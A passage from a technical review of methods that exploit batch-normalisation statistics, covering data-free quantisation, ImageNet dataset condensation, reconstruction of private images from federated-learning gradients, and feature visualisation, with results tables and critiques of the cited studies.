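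Matching the stored batch-normalisation statistics doesn't rule out adversarial patterns. A single-step attack like that of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the images' divergence from those statistics 3.3-fold on the CIFAR-10 network. On a network trained to recognise house numbers, however, the attacked images had only 0.9 times the divergence of the originals.

### ZeroQ

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2020) independently developed a similar method in *ZeroQ*. Their loss is the squared difference in means and standard deviations, again with no class term. On eight graphics processors, making 32 images from a ResNet-50 took three seconds, and the complete quantisation took less than 30 seconds. The method also works for object detection, where an image has no single class to maximise. A detector quantised to an average of 6 bits per weight scored 35.9 in average precision, down from 36.4.

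ZeroQ uses its images to set the activation ranges and to find which layers need more bits. To find those layers, it quantises one layer at a time and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. With weights averaging 4 bits, a ResNet-50 reached 75.44% accuracy using noise, 75.80% using ZeroQ's images and 75.95% using training photographs. For the smaller MobileNet-V2, the figures were 66.73%, 68.83% and 69.06%. ZeroQ's images close most of the gap between noise and photographs, but for the ResNet-50 that gap is only half a percentage point.

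### SRe2L: condensing ImageNet

Teaching a new network is a harder test. Many earlier condensation methods alternated between training a network on the synthetic images and changing the images in response to real data. This takes too much memory and time for full-size ImageNet. Yin, Xing and Shen (2023), in *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel*, separated the two tasks. Their method, SRe2L, has three stages:

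1. Squeeze: train a network on the real dataset in the ordinary way, or download one. For ImageNet, they used a published ResNet-18 with 69.76% accuracy.
2. Recover: start from Gaussian noise and minimise the classification loss plus DeepInversion's statistics penalty. At each step, cut out a random part of the image, enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels and update only that part. The best results took 4,000 steps.
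3. Relabel: take random crops of the finished images and store the network's class probabilities for each crop.

These stored probabilities are soft labels, whereas a hard label gives only the class. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a temperature of 20, which spreads the probability more evenly. Without this step, logits of 12, 8 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0. With it, they give about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, so the student also learns which other classes a crop resembles.

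With 50 synthetic images per class, about 4% of the size of ImageNet, the best student, a ResNet-101, reached 60.8% accuracy on real photographs. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 27.9%, at a lower resolution. The ResNet-101 is much larger than the ResNet-18 that produced the images. A ResNet-18 student reached 21.3% with ten images per class, 46.8% with 50 and 57.0% with 200.

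The next table shows what the image prior and the random crops contributed for a ResNet-18 student. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

| Additions to the loss and search | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation and pixel size | 29.87% | 22.92% |
| Total variation | 29.92% | 23.15% |
| Pixel size | 30.11% | 40.81% |
| Neither | 30.30% | 40.37% |
| Neither, with random crops | 37.88% | 46.71% |

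On ImageNet, the total variation penalty lowered accuracy by 17 points. It may have removed detail the student could have learned from, though a smaller weight might have done less harm. Random crops raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points. They also produced images with several volcano tops or shark bodies spread across the whole frame. Photographs rarely look like this, but almost any crop of these images shows something of the class. Every row in the table uses statistics matching, so the table doesn't measure how much the statistics contributed.

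### Students of a different design

To include transformers, Yin, Xing and Shen replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and added another batch-normalisation layer inside each feed-forward block. They then trained students on images and labels from either this network or the ResNet-18.

| Source of images and labels | DeiT-Tiny student | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student | ResNet-101 student |
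|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny with batch normalisation | 25.36% | 24.69% | 31.15% | 33.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.41% | 46.71% | 55.29% | 60.81% |

The ResNet-18 images transfer well to larger ResNets but poorly to the transformer. Yin, Xing and Shen attribute this to transformers needing more data. That may explain the low scores in the first column, but not why the transformer learned better from the other transformer's images while every ResNet learned worse from them. Part of what makes the images or labels useful must be specific to the type of network. Even with stored batch statistics, the transformer teacher was a worse source than the ResNet-18, though the two teachers differ in other ways.

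Even within one model family, a more accurate teacher does not always produce better training images. With 4,000 recovery steps on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 35.41% accuracy when trained on images from a ResNet-50, compared with 46.73% on images from a ResNet-18.

### Longer teacher training, worse students

Yin, Xing and Shen also varied how long they trained the teacher on Tiny-ImageNet. The more epochs they trained it for, the worse its student performed.

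| Teacher | 50 passes | 100 passes | 200 passes | 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.88% | 37.49% | 32.18% | 23.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.19% | 33.63% | 30.65% | 26.43% |

Blending training images had a similar effect. With CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, the ResNet-18's student reached only 25.90%. Yin, Xing and Shen conclude that longer training or stronger augmentation makes it harder to recover data from a network.

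This fits poorly with the explanation based on neural collapse, because longer training should strengthen collapse and so make the deepest statistics more informative about the class. But stronger collapse also leaves the student less to learn from the teacher's probabilities.

The labels alone might account for the decline. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, trained students on real Tiny-ImageNet photographs with soft labels from different stages of a teacher's training. Late in training, the teacher's accuracy held steady at about 38%, but its probabilities became sharper and its students did worse. Raising the temperature only partly solved this. In SRe2L, the same network makes the images and the labels, so the experiment with longer training can't separate their effects. Pairing images from the 400-pass teacher with labels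 from the 50-pass teacher would separate them.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Qin and colleagues tested SRe2L's images most directly, by replacing them with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and keeping SRe2L's labelling method, which stores 300 soft labels per image. They also tried giving each photograph a single soft label or only a hard label. All the students in the table and the networks that supplied the soft labels are ResNet-18s.

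| Images and labels | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs, hard labels | 0.6% | 3.9% | 20.4% | 37.8% |
| Random photographs, one soft label each | 6.6% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Random photographs, 300 soft labels each | 1.6% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| SRe2L images, 300 soft labels each | 2.9% | 21.3% | 46.8% | 57.0% |

At 50 images per class, soft labels raise the accuracy of a classifier trained on random photographs by 34 points. Replacing the photographs with SRe2L's images then lowers it by 7.5 points. A single soft label per photograph is enough to match SRe2L.

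The labels help because they record which classes resemble one another. When Qin and colleagues swapped the probability of a highly ranked class with that of the lowest-ranked one, students learned less, but swapping that of a low-ranked class made little difference. The best labels also depend on the number of images. With very little data, broad resemblances between animals seem more useful than exact answers. For one picture of a German shepherd, the teacher that worked best with one image per class ranked "bison" first, at only 2%, while the teacher that worked best with ten images per class ranked the correct breed first.

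The same objection applies to the 60.8% result. In *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025), a ResNet-101 trained on 50 random photographs per class with soft labels reached 62.1%. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 reached 58.0% with batches of 32 and 52.4% with batches of 1,024. That difference is almost as large as the one between SRe2L's images and photographs, so comparisons between papers with different training settings are unreliable. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) also warns that results depend heavily on label type, augmentation and optimisation details.

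*DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that soft labels train a network to accuracy well above chance even when the images are random noise rather than photographs. Frank and Davis found much the same with noise and shader patterns.

*Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that random photographs with soft labels beat every method of SRe2L's general type on ImageNet and CIFAR, but lost on Tiny-ImageNet and on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds. The paper suggests that random photographs of similar classes are often ambiguous, whereas the optimised images are typical examples.

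Hard labels give a clearer test of the images because the teacher cannot add information through the labels. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) tested five large-scale methods with hard labels. Only RDED, which assembles its images from pieces of real photographs, reliably beat random photographs on ImageNet. With plentiful soft labels, the choice of images hardly mattered.

These results are damaging for SRe2L as a condensation method, because anyone condensing a dataset has its photographs and can take a random sample of them instead. They matter less to someone who has only the network.

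### One target for every batch

SRe2L's images also lack variety. As in DeepInversion, nothing in the loss rewards variety, and every batch has the same target. Fifty volcano images from fifty batches therefore differ only because of the starting noise and the random crops.

Suppose a channel's stored variance of 6 consists of 3 from differences between positions within an image, 2 from differences between classes, and 1 from differences between images of the same class. A batch with one image per class has no variation within a class, but it can still reach 6 if the contribution from differences between classes rises from 2 to 3. Fifty identical batches could all match the stored variance this way without penalty, and the finished set would then contain fifty copies of each image.

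Strict matching also makes a synthetic batch fit the stored statistics more closely than a random batch of real photographs would. In this example, the means of individual photographs have a variance of 2 + 1 = 3, so the mean of a random batch of 100 photographs would typically miss the stored mean by √(3/100), or 0.17. The penalty pushes the synthetic batch's error towards zero.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization*, found both effects in ZeroQ's images. They passed 256 of these images and 256 photographs through a ResNet-18. In the channel they plotted, the synthetic activations followed the stored distribution almost exactly, while those of the photographs were offset from it. The mean and standard deviation of each synthetic image also lay close to the stored values, although the batch penalty would have allowed them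 to scatter as widely as those of the photographs did.

### Relaxing the match

Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed a margin of error. Their penalty for layer $l$ is

$$\bigl\lVert \max(|\hat\mu_l - \mu_l| - \delta_l,\, 0) \bigr\rVert_2^2 + \bigl\lVert \max(|\hat\sigma_l - \sigma_l| - \gamma_l,\, 0) \bigr\rVert_2^2$$

where $\delta_l$ and $\gamma_l$ are the margins for the mean and the standard deviation. With a stored mean of 3.8 and a margin of 1.5, a synthetic mean of 4.8 costs nothing, and a mean of 6.3 costs (2.5 − 1.5)² = 1. They also gave each image in a batch extra weight on the penalty of a different layer, so that the images no longer all had the same objective.

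They had no real images from which to set the margins, so they passed 1,024 noise images through the network, measured how far the images' statistics lay from the stored ones, and set each margin at the 90th percentile of these differences. These margins are wide enough to contain most of the differences that noise produces, so the search probably begins with much of the penalty already at zero and corrects only the worst mismatches. Accuracy nevertheless rose as they increased the percentile from 0 to 90, then dropped sharply at 100.

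For a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations, the relaxed penalty raised accuracy from 26.04% to 33.39%. The layer weighting alone gave 27.12%, and the two together gave 34.53%. The combined result exceeds the 31.86% from calibrating with real photographs, but the comparison depends on how the program chooses the ranges.

| Images for calibration | Range from minimum to maximum | Range from percentiles | Range with least squared error |
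|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroQ | 26.04% | 32.24% | 39.39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 34.53% | 38.76% | 40.00% |
| Real photographs | 31.86% | 42.83% | 41.45% |

With the first rule, a single extreme activation widens the quantisation steps for the whole layer. With the other two rules, which limit the influence of extreme values, real photographs give the best results and the advantage over ZeroQ shrinks from 8.5 points to 0.6. Part of the benefit of variety therefore came from compensating for the crude first rule.

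Another test used the images to learn whether to round each weight up or down. With 3-bit weights, accuracy rose from 49.86% for ZeroQ's images to 56.09% with Zhang and colleagues' method. Adding class labels raised it to 58.27%, and an image prior raised it to 61.32%, compared with 64.16% for real photographs. The prior helped here but hurt in SRe2L, so whether smoother images are better depends on their use. *Diverse Sample Generation* (2021) extends the method with a third technique, which discourages correlation between the images.

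### More variety in condensed datasets

*Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) describes two remedies for the lack of variety in SRe2L's images. G-VBSM matches several kinds of statistics in several networks, so the images no longer share a single target. DELT gives each image a different number of optimisation steps. Researchers are also still working on the statistics, for example in *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026).

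Recent comparisons also limit the number of soft labels, because the labels take up more space than the images. For 50,000 images with 300 labels each and 1,000 probabilities per label, the total is 15 billion numbers, or 30 GB at two bytes each. *Hard Labels In!* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.33 GB for the labels and 750 MB for the images.

With only a few labels per image, a misleading crop, such as part of a cat that looks like a rabbit, has more influence. If the probabilities for different crops have a total variance of $V$, the average over $s$ crops has an expected squared error of $V/s$ from this source, so this error is 60 times as large with five labels as with 300. Cui and colleagues reduce the problem by training first on soft labels, then on heavily smoothed hard labels, then on soft labels again. With 285 MB of labels, this reached 42.7% on ImageNet, compared with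 33.7% for LPLD, an earlier method that stores fewer labels and makes SRe2L's images more varied.

They also applied this training schedule to images from four sources, with a total of 300 soft labels per class regardless of how many images shared them. RDED uses pieces of real photographs, and FADRM combines real photographs with optimised images.

| Source of images | 10 per class | 20 per class | 50 per class |
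|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 37.5% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| LPLD | 36.2% | 43.9% | 44.9% |
| FADRM | 43.0% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| RDED | 30.4% | 39.8% | 46.0% |

With ten images per class, SRe2L is 7 points better than RDED, perhaps because optimisation fits more of the class into each picture. Going from 20 to 50 images adds only 1.2 points for SRe2L but 6.2 for RDED, which ends up ahead. SRe2L's additional images may mostly repeat the first ones. LPLD also gains only one point over that range, so its greater variety does not solve the problem. FADRM has the highest accuracy at every size, which suggests that optimised images are most useful for condensation when combined with real ones.

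## Recovering private images from gradients

In federated learning, hospitals or phone owners train a shared network on their own images and send a central server only the resulting changes to the weights. Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct the private images from those changes. In an experiment, researchers can compare the reconstruction with the original image and measure how much matching batch-normalisation statistics improves it over using the gradient alone. Images made for distillation or quantisation don't allow this comparison, because they have no original and only need to train a good student network.

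### Matching the gradient

In the simplest case, a client sends the gradient from one small batch. This is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the pixels. If $g_l$ is its part for layer $l$, the reconstruction is the batch that comes closest to producing the same gradient:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \sum_l \bigl\lVert \nabla_{W_l}\mathcal{L}(x, y) - g_l \bigr\rVert_2 + \mathcal{R}(x)$$

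Here $W_l$ is the layer's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the labels and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the priors. The gradient alone may not be enough to determine the images, even though a ResNet-50's gradient has about 25 million values, one for each weight, and eight ImageNet pictures have only 1.2 million pixel values. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that two different inputs can have the same gradient even in a large network.

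*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) introduced GradInversion, which works on batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs. For $\mathcal{R}$, it uses the image prior and statistics penalty from DeepInversion, which some of the same researchers had developed, and it adds a term for agreement between runs. Convolutional networks are largely insensitive to position, so searches from different starting noise place the same object in slightly different positions. GradInversion runs several searches together, aligns their images and penalises each image's distance from the average.

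The recovered images were scored with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a trained network's features (lower is closer), and PSNR, which is based on pixel errors (higher is closer). For eight images and a ResNet-50, gradient matching with no priors gave noisy pictures and an LPIPS of 0.919. Adding the image prior and statistics matching lowered this to 0.655, and adding agreement between eight runs lowered it to 0.484.

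The mismatch between the gradients also fell, from 4.19 to 3.21 and then 2.69. If the search always found the best match, adding a penalty could not reduce the mismatch. The search without priors must therefore have missed the best match, and the added terms helped it recover information that was already in the gradient.

### Statistics of the dataset and of the batch

Yin and colleagues tried two targets for the statistics penalty: the network's stored statistics, which describe the whole dataset, and the means and variances of the private batch. The table compares both with DeepInversion, which they gave the correct labels but no gradient, and with Inverting Gradients, an earlier method that matches gradients and uses total variation as its only prior.

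| Method | Target of the statistics penalty | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| DeepInversion | whole dataset | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| Inverting Gradients | none | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| GradInversion | whole dataset | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion | private batch | 12.93 | 0.484 |

DeepInversion's pictures contain no information about the private images except their classes, yet their LPIPS is little more than half that of noise. An image can therefore get a lower LPIPS partly by looking like any photograph. GradInversion with dataset-wide statistics has a better LPIPS than Inverting Gradients but a slightly worse PSNR, so its pictures may look more natural without being closer to the originals pixel by pixel. Using the batch's own statistics instead improves both scores.

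Even the best PSNR corresponds to a typical error of 0.23 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reconstructions are not exact copies, but they can still be used to identify an image. With batches of 48, about 28% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any other image in the dataset, as measured by network features. Other reconstructions were missing whole objects, including a diver and a bird, or had parts of a face in the wrong places.

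Jeon and colleagues measured the effect of the batch's own statistics separately, using batches of four ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Adding these statistics to gradient matching and total variation raised the PSNR from 13.78 to 15.52 and lowered the LPIPS from 0.438 to 0.365. Their ResNet-18 was untrained, so the gain must have come from information the statistics contain about these four pictures, not from anything the network had learned about photographs. Used this way, the statistics are additional measurements of the private data rather than a prior. A ResNet-50 provides 6,640 of these measurements per image for a batch of eight.

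An image generator trained on ImageNet, used as a prior without batch statistics, did about as well in the same test, with a PSNR of 15.58 and an LPIPS of 0.302. Combining the generator with batch statistics gave 16.31 and 0.286, so they contain partly different information.

### The objection to knowing the batch's statistics

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) objected that leading attacks assumed the attacker knows the private batch's statistics. Some distributed training systems share these statistics, but federated learning doesn't require it. GradInversion's code was not available, so they tested Inverting Gradients, whose published code relied on the same statistics to normalise the candidate images.

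They tried two ways of using dataset-wide statistics instead. Normalising the candidates with them gave poor results. This is expected because the client normalised its images with different values, so even the true images would not reproduce the gradient. Normalising each candidate batch with its own statistics and using the dataset-wide values only as a penalty worked better. The true images then reproduce the gradient, although the penalty still pulls the search away from them.

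For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, this second approach gave an average LPIPS of 0.49, compared with 0.41 when the private statistics were known. For batches of 32, the figures were 0.48 and 0.45. These losses are modest, and the one for batches of 16 may be half as large, because another table in the same paper gives the 0.41 figure as 0.45. The best reconstruction in each test matters more for privacy, and it worsened more, with its LPIPS rising from 0.21 to 0.30 for batches of 16 and from 0.18 to 0.29 for batches of 32.

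Without the private statistics, the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable, even in the best of five runs. The objection is therefore stronger for large photographs than for small pictures, though the ImageNet evidence consists of a few examples rather than an average. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping batch normalisation without sharing the private batch's statistics.

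### What the running statistics reveal

That advice has to cover the running statistics too. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) points out that after one training step at the default momentum of 0.1, a client's running mean is 90% the old value and 10% the mean of its private batch. Earlier attacks used this blend as the target. But the server sent out the old value, so it can calculate the batch's mean from the blend.

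Suppose a channel's old running mean and variance are 3.8 and 6, and the client trains on one image whose mean and variance in that channel are 6 and 2.5. The new running mean is 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.02. Ignoring the small correction for the $n - 1$ denominator, the new running variance is 5.65. The server can recover the image's mean from the two running means, as (4.02 − 0.9 × 3.8)/0.1 = 6. The table gives the statistics penalty in this channel for the true image and for a different image whose statistics exactly match the dataset's averages.

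| Target (mean, variance) | Penalty for the true image | Penalty for the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset-wide (3.8, 6) | 5.70 | 0 |
| Blend (4.02, 5.65) | 5.13 | 0.57 |
| Exact (6, 2.5) | 0 | 5.70 |

The dataset-wide target and the blend both favour the wrong image, and only the exact target favours the true one.

The difference matters most for small batches. In the earlier example, the mean of a random batch of 100 photographs was typically 0.17 away from the stored mean. For a batch of eight the gap would be 0.6, and for a single photograph 1.7. Dataset-wide statistics are therefore a reasonable target for DeepInversion's large batches but a misleading one for a single private image.

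Valadi and colleagues compared the targets on 16 CIFAR-10 images using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18, which normalises before each convolution instead of after it. SSIM was 0.054 with the exact statistics and 0.030 with the blend. When they assumed the client shared no running statistics, they took the values from other images and got 0.040, although they chose those images by how good the result was.

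The one-channel example predicts this order, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. In the ordinary, post-activation ResNet-18, pictures recovered with exact statistics had an SSIM of 0.041, and nothing in them was recognisable. In the pre-activation network, pictures with lower scores still showed some of the content. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM separates success from failure only weakly here, and they also judged the pictures by eye.

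### Several training steps, and medical images

Recovering exact statistics works for a single training step, but clients often take many steps before sending an update, and the running statistics then mix several batches. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Eight simulated clients had between 8 and 512 images each, and a ninth had one.

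For the client with one image, reconstruction required both a penalty on the updated statistics and a simulation of how they change during training. The other clients did not leak recognisable images. In late rounds, their reconstructions began to look like real X-rays, but none matched any X-ray in the training data. Realism is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction is correct, particularly when the search starts from an average of other X-rays, as it did here.

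Hatamizadeh and colleagues allow for this by comparing each reconstruction's score with that of the starting image and counting only an improvement as leakage. For one X-ray, the average image they started from had an SSIM of 0.37, far above anything in the CIFAR-10 test, although it contained no information about that patient.

*Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) argues that batch-normalisation statistics leak more in medicine because medical images within one dataset vary less than photographs. If all images in a dataset have similar statistics, the dataset-wide values are close to those of any batch, which makes them a more accurate target but less useful for distinguishing one patient from another.

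### Newer networks

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction without learned priors "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations". They tried to reconstruct a single photograph from the gradients of each of five ImageNet networks, given the correct label and a penalty based on statistics estimated from other images. Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced its result to noise. Reconstruction also failed on three object detectors, including the widely used YOLOv8-nano, when clients trained them in training mode.

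Batch normalisation's stored statistics can help an attacker reconstruct private images. In training mode, however, each layer normalises with statistics that depend on those images, which seems to make the gradient harder to invert. Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct images from the post-activation ResNet-18 in inference mode, where the statistics are fixed, but the network resisted the attack in training mode even when the attacker had the exact statistics.

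They also tested how much any prior could help by starting the search from the private image itself with varying amounts of added noise. On CIFAR-10, with networks adapted to small images, the search recovered the image from any starting point with Swin-T and SwinV2-T. With three other networks, the reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image. With MaxViT-T, one of the three, LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the added noise increased. A good prior would make reconstructions from these three networks look better without showing that the image had been recovered from the gradient.

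Valadi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence that recovery is "improbable". They used one target per setting and chose the ImageNet photograph because it was vulnerable in Swin-T, which may make the other networks look safer by comparison. Small medical networks often resemble the designs that proved vulnerable.

### Statistics borrowed from another network

They also exclude attacks with learned priors. The main exception is *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022), which reconstructed images from the gradients of vision transformers. These models store no batch statistics, so *GradViT* passed the candidate images through a separate ResNet-50 and matched that network's running statistics instead. The ResNet-50 took no part in the client's training step, so its statistics are only a prior on how photographs look.

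For eight ImageNet photographs and the standard transformer ViT-B/16, they added the terms one at a time:

| Terms in the search | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, image prior and agreement between runs | 11.43 | 0.498 |
| With borrowed statistics from the start | 11.29 | 0.504 |
| With borrowed statistics only in the second half | 13.40 | 0.412 |
| With a penalty on visible joins between patches | 15.52 | 0.295 |

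The borrowed statistics did not help while the content of the images was still emerging. They did help when added later in the search, but the gradient also had less weight from that point, which may account for some of the gain. The largest improvement came from the penalty on joins between patches, which addresses a problem specific to transformers, where the search can recover the patches correctly but put them in the wrong order.

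Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise when they tried to reconstruct a single photograph from a ViT-B/16's gradients, and they attribute GradViT's success to its prior. The prior can't be the whole explanation, because GradViT reached an LPIPS of 0.498 without the borrowed batch-normalisation statistics, close to GradInversion's best result on a ResNet-50. Valadi and colleagues did not run GradViT, so differences in the networks or the search may also explain the disagreement.

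They also argue that a server may not have a prior suited to the private data. Bouros and Liavas (2026) make the same point in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* about image generators, which need training data similar to the private images. A suitable prior is easy to get for ordinary photographs, since anyone can download a ResNet-50. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used the same network for faces. In a test with 15,000 people, the reconstructions were enough to identify everyone in a batch of four and 75% of those in a batch of eight. They did not repeat the face test without the network's batch-normalisation statistics, so it does not show how much the prior contributed.

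## Feature visualisation: recognisable images and faithful ones

Unlike a reconstructed private photograph, a feature visualisation has no original to compare it with. The image should show what a class logit or an inner neuron responds to, so a person must be able to recognise something in it, and the network must use what the person recognises. Recent methods have made the images much easier to recognise by using more information from real photographs, but this makes it harder to tell how much of an image comes from the network.

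### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

In Fourier coordinates, each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. The method in *Feature Visualization* leaves both free. MACO, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

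$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(x')\rvert$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves, $\varphi$ contains the phases, and the average runs over photographs $x'$.

Changing only the phases of a set of waves can greatly change the shape of their sum. The waves $\sin t$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3t$ add up to a rough square wave, with steep edges and a maximum of 0.94. If the finer wave moves by half its wavelength, the sum has pointed peaks that reach 1.33. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. They had also found that images optimised in ordinary Fourier coordinates on a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

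MACO needs only two random alterations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. When images were optimised against a variant of ResNet-50, six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of those made with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% of those made in ordinary Fourier coordinates. The FID barely improved, from 318.15 to 312.66.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons behind a prediction, on the grounds that fixing the Fourier magnitudes keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. This claim is too strong, because natural magnitudes with random phases produce only cloudy noise. The constraint also does little to prevent repetition. It rules out a perfectly regular pattern, because the energy of such a pattern is concentrated in a few frequencies, but an image of twenty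 eyes scattered at irregular distances can have an ordinary spectrum.

### VITAL: matching whole distributions

To visualise a class, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes 50 random photographs of it and records the activations in several layers of the network. It then changes a single noise image until each channel's activations have nearly the same distribution as in the photographs. The loss also includes DeepInversion's image prior, but it has no term for the class, so the method does not maximise the logit.

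DeepInversion's means and variances would be enough if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, but Görgün and colleagues found that they often do not. Suppose that a channel responds to dogs' ears, and that its layer has only four positions:

| | Activations by position | Mean | Variance | Activations in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with one ear | 1, 5, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 5 |
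| Synthetic image | 3, 3, −1, 3 | 2 | 3 | −1, 3, 3, 3 |

The photograph has one clear ear. The synthetic image has a weaker, ear-like texture across three quarters of its area. A penalty on the mean and variance is zero for both images.

VITAL sorts the activations and compares the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $D$ activations in a channel of the synthetic image, and $a^{(n)}_{(i)}$ is the same for the $n$-th of $N$ photographs, the loss for the channel is

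$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Bigl(a_{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a^{(n)}_{(i)}\Bigr)^2$$

In the example, all four differences are 2 in size, so the loss is 4. Its gradient raises the −1 towards 1, lowers two of the 3s towards 1 and raises the remaining 3 towards 5. The texture fades in most places and becomes a strong response in one.

Sorting discards positions, so the ear may appear anywhere. It also treats each channel separately. VITAL's first-layer loss would therefore be zero too for the synthetic "dog" that He and colleagues constructed, with its ear and eye in different places, and only a later layer could reveal the mistake. This may be why the method has trouble with complicated arrangements. Görgün and colleagues list an ambulance, a vacuum cleaner and a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure among its failures.

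VITAL uses far more information about real images than DeepInversion does. In a ResNet-50, it matches the roughly 2.3 million activations that an image produces across five stages, so each class has that many target values. DeepInversion uses the network's stored batch-normalisation statistics, which total 53,120 values for all classes together. VITAL also needs photographs of every class, though five per class are enough for a fairly good result. DeepInversion needs no photographs, and MACO needs only one average spectrum, which anyone can compute from any large collection of photographs.

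### Relevance weights for inner neurons

An inner neuron has no labelled class to take photographs from, so Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most strongly, with no more than one from each image. These patches also contain things the neuron ignores. For example, many of the top patches for a neuron that detects beaks may include grass, and matching all activations would then put grass in the visualisation.

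They therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method for explaining predictions, calculates these scores by working backwards from the neuron and dividing its activation among the units that contributed to it. If a grass channel has an activation of 5 at some position but a relevance of 0 for the beak neuron, the product is 0, so the channel does not push the image towards containing grass.

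The same weights can be applied to a class. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the ordinary VITAL image shows a whole mushroom. With relevance weights, little remains except the cap and its colouring, which seem to be what the network uses to identify the class. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between making an image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. Their scores for class images come from the version without relevance weights.

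### How often CLIP recognises the images

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class with each method. The table shows the share of images that the inverted network and CLIP assigned to the intended class. The photographs are ones the inverted network had classified correctly.

| Images | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP, images from ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 itself | CLIP, images from DenseNet-121 |
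|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.30% | 6.73% | 15.53% | 4.87% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 9.20% | 9.33% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 100.00% | 10.00% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 99.93% | 58.70% |
| Real photographs | | 69.11% | | 70.64% |

CLIP recognises VITAL's images from the ResNet-50 almost as often as photographs. It recognises VITAL's images from one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, more often than photographs (68.17% against 64.78%). The images are not more realistic than photographs, and Görgün and colleagues compare their style to Manet's paintings. A high CLIP score probably means that the image shows a typical example of the class without distractions.

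A ResNet-18 recognised DeepInversion's images more often than real photographs, either because they were unusually clear examples or because they contained patterns that ImageNet classifiers share. If they were simply clear examples, CLIP should also recognise them more often than photographs, as it does some of VITAL's images, but it recognises them much less often. Shared patterns are therefore the more likely explanation, although the two tests used different sets of images.

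The table's comparison between methods is not entirely even. Unlike DeepInversion, VITAL uses photographs of the target class, matches whole distributions and optimises one image at a time. Görgün and colleagues did not test class-specific means and variances, so the improvement may come more from the photographs than from the sorting. They also adapted DeepInversion's settings from its published code and do not report tuning them for the DenseNet-121.

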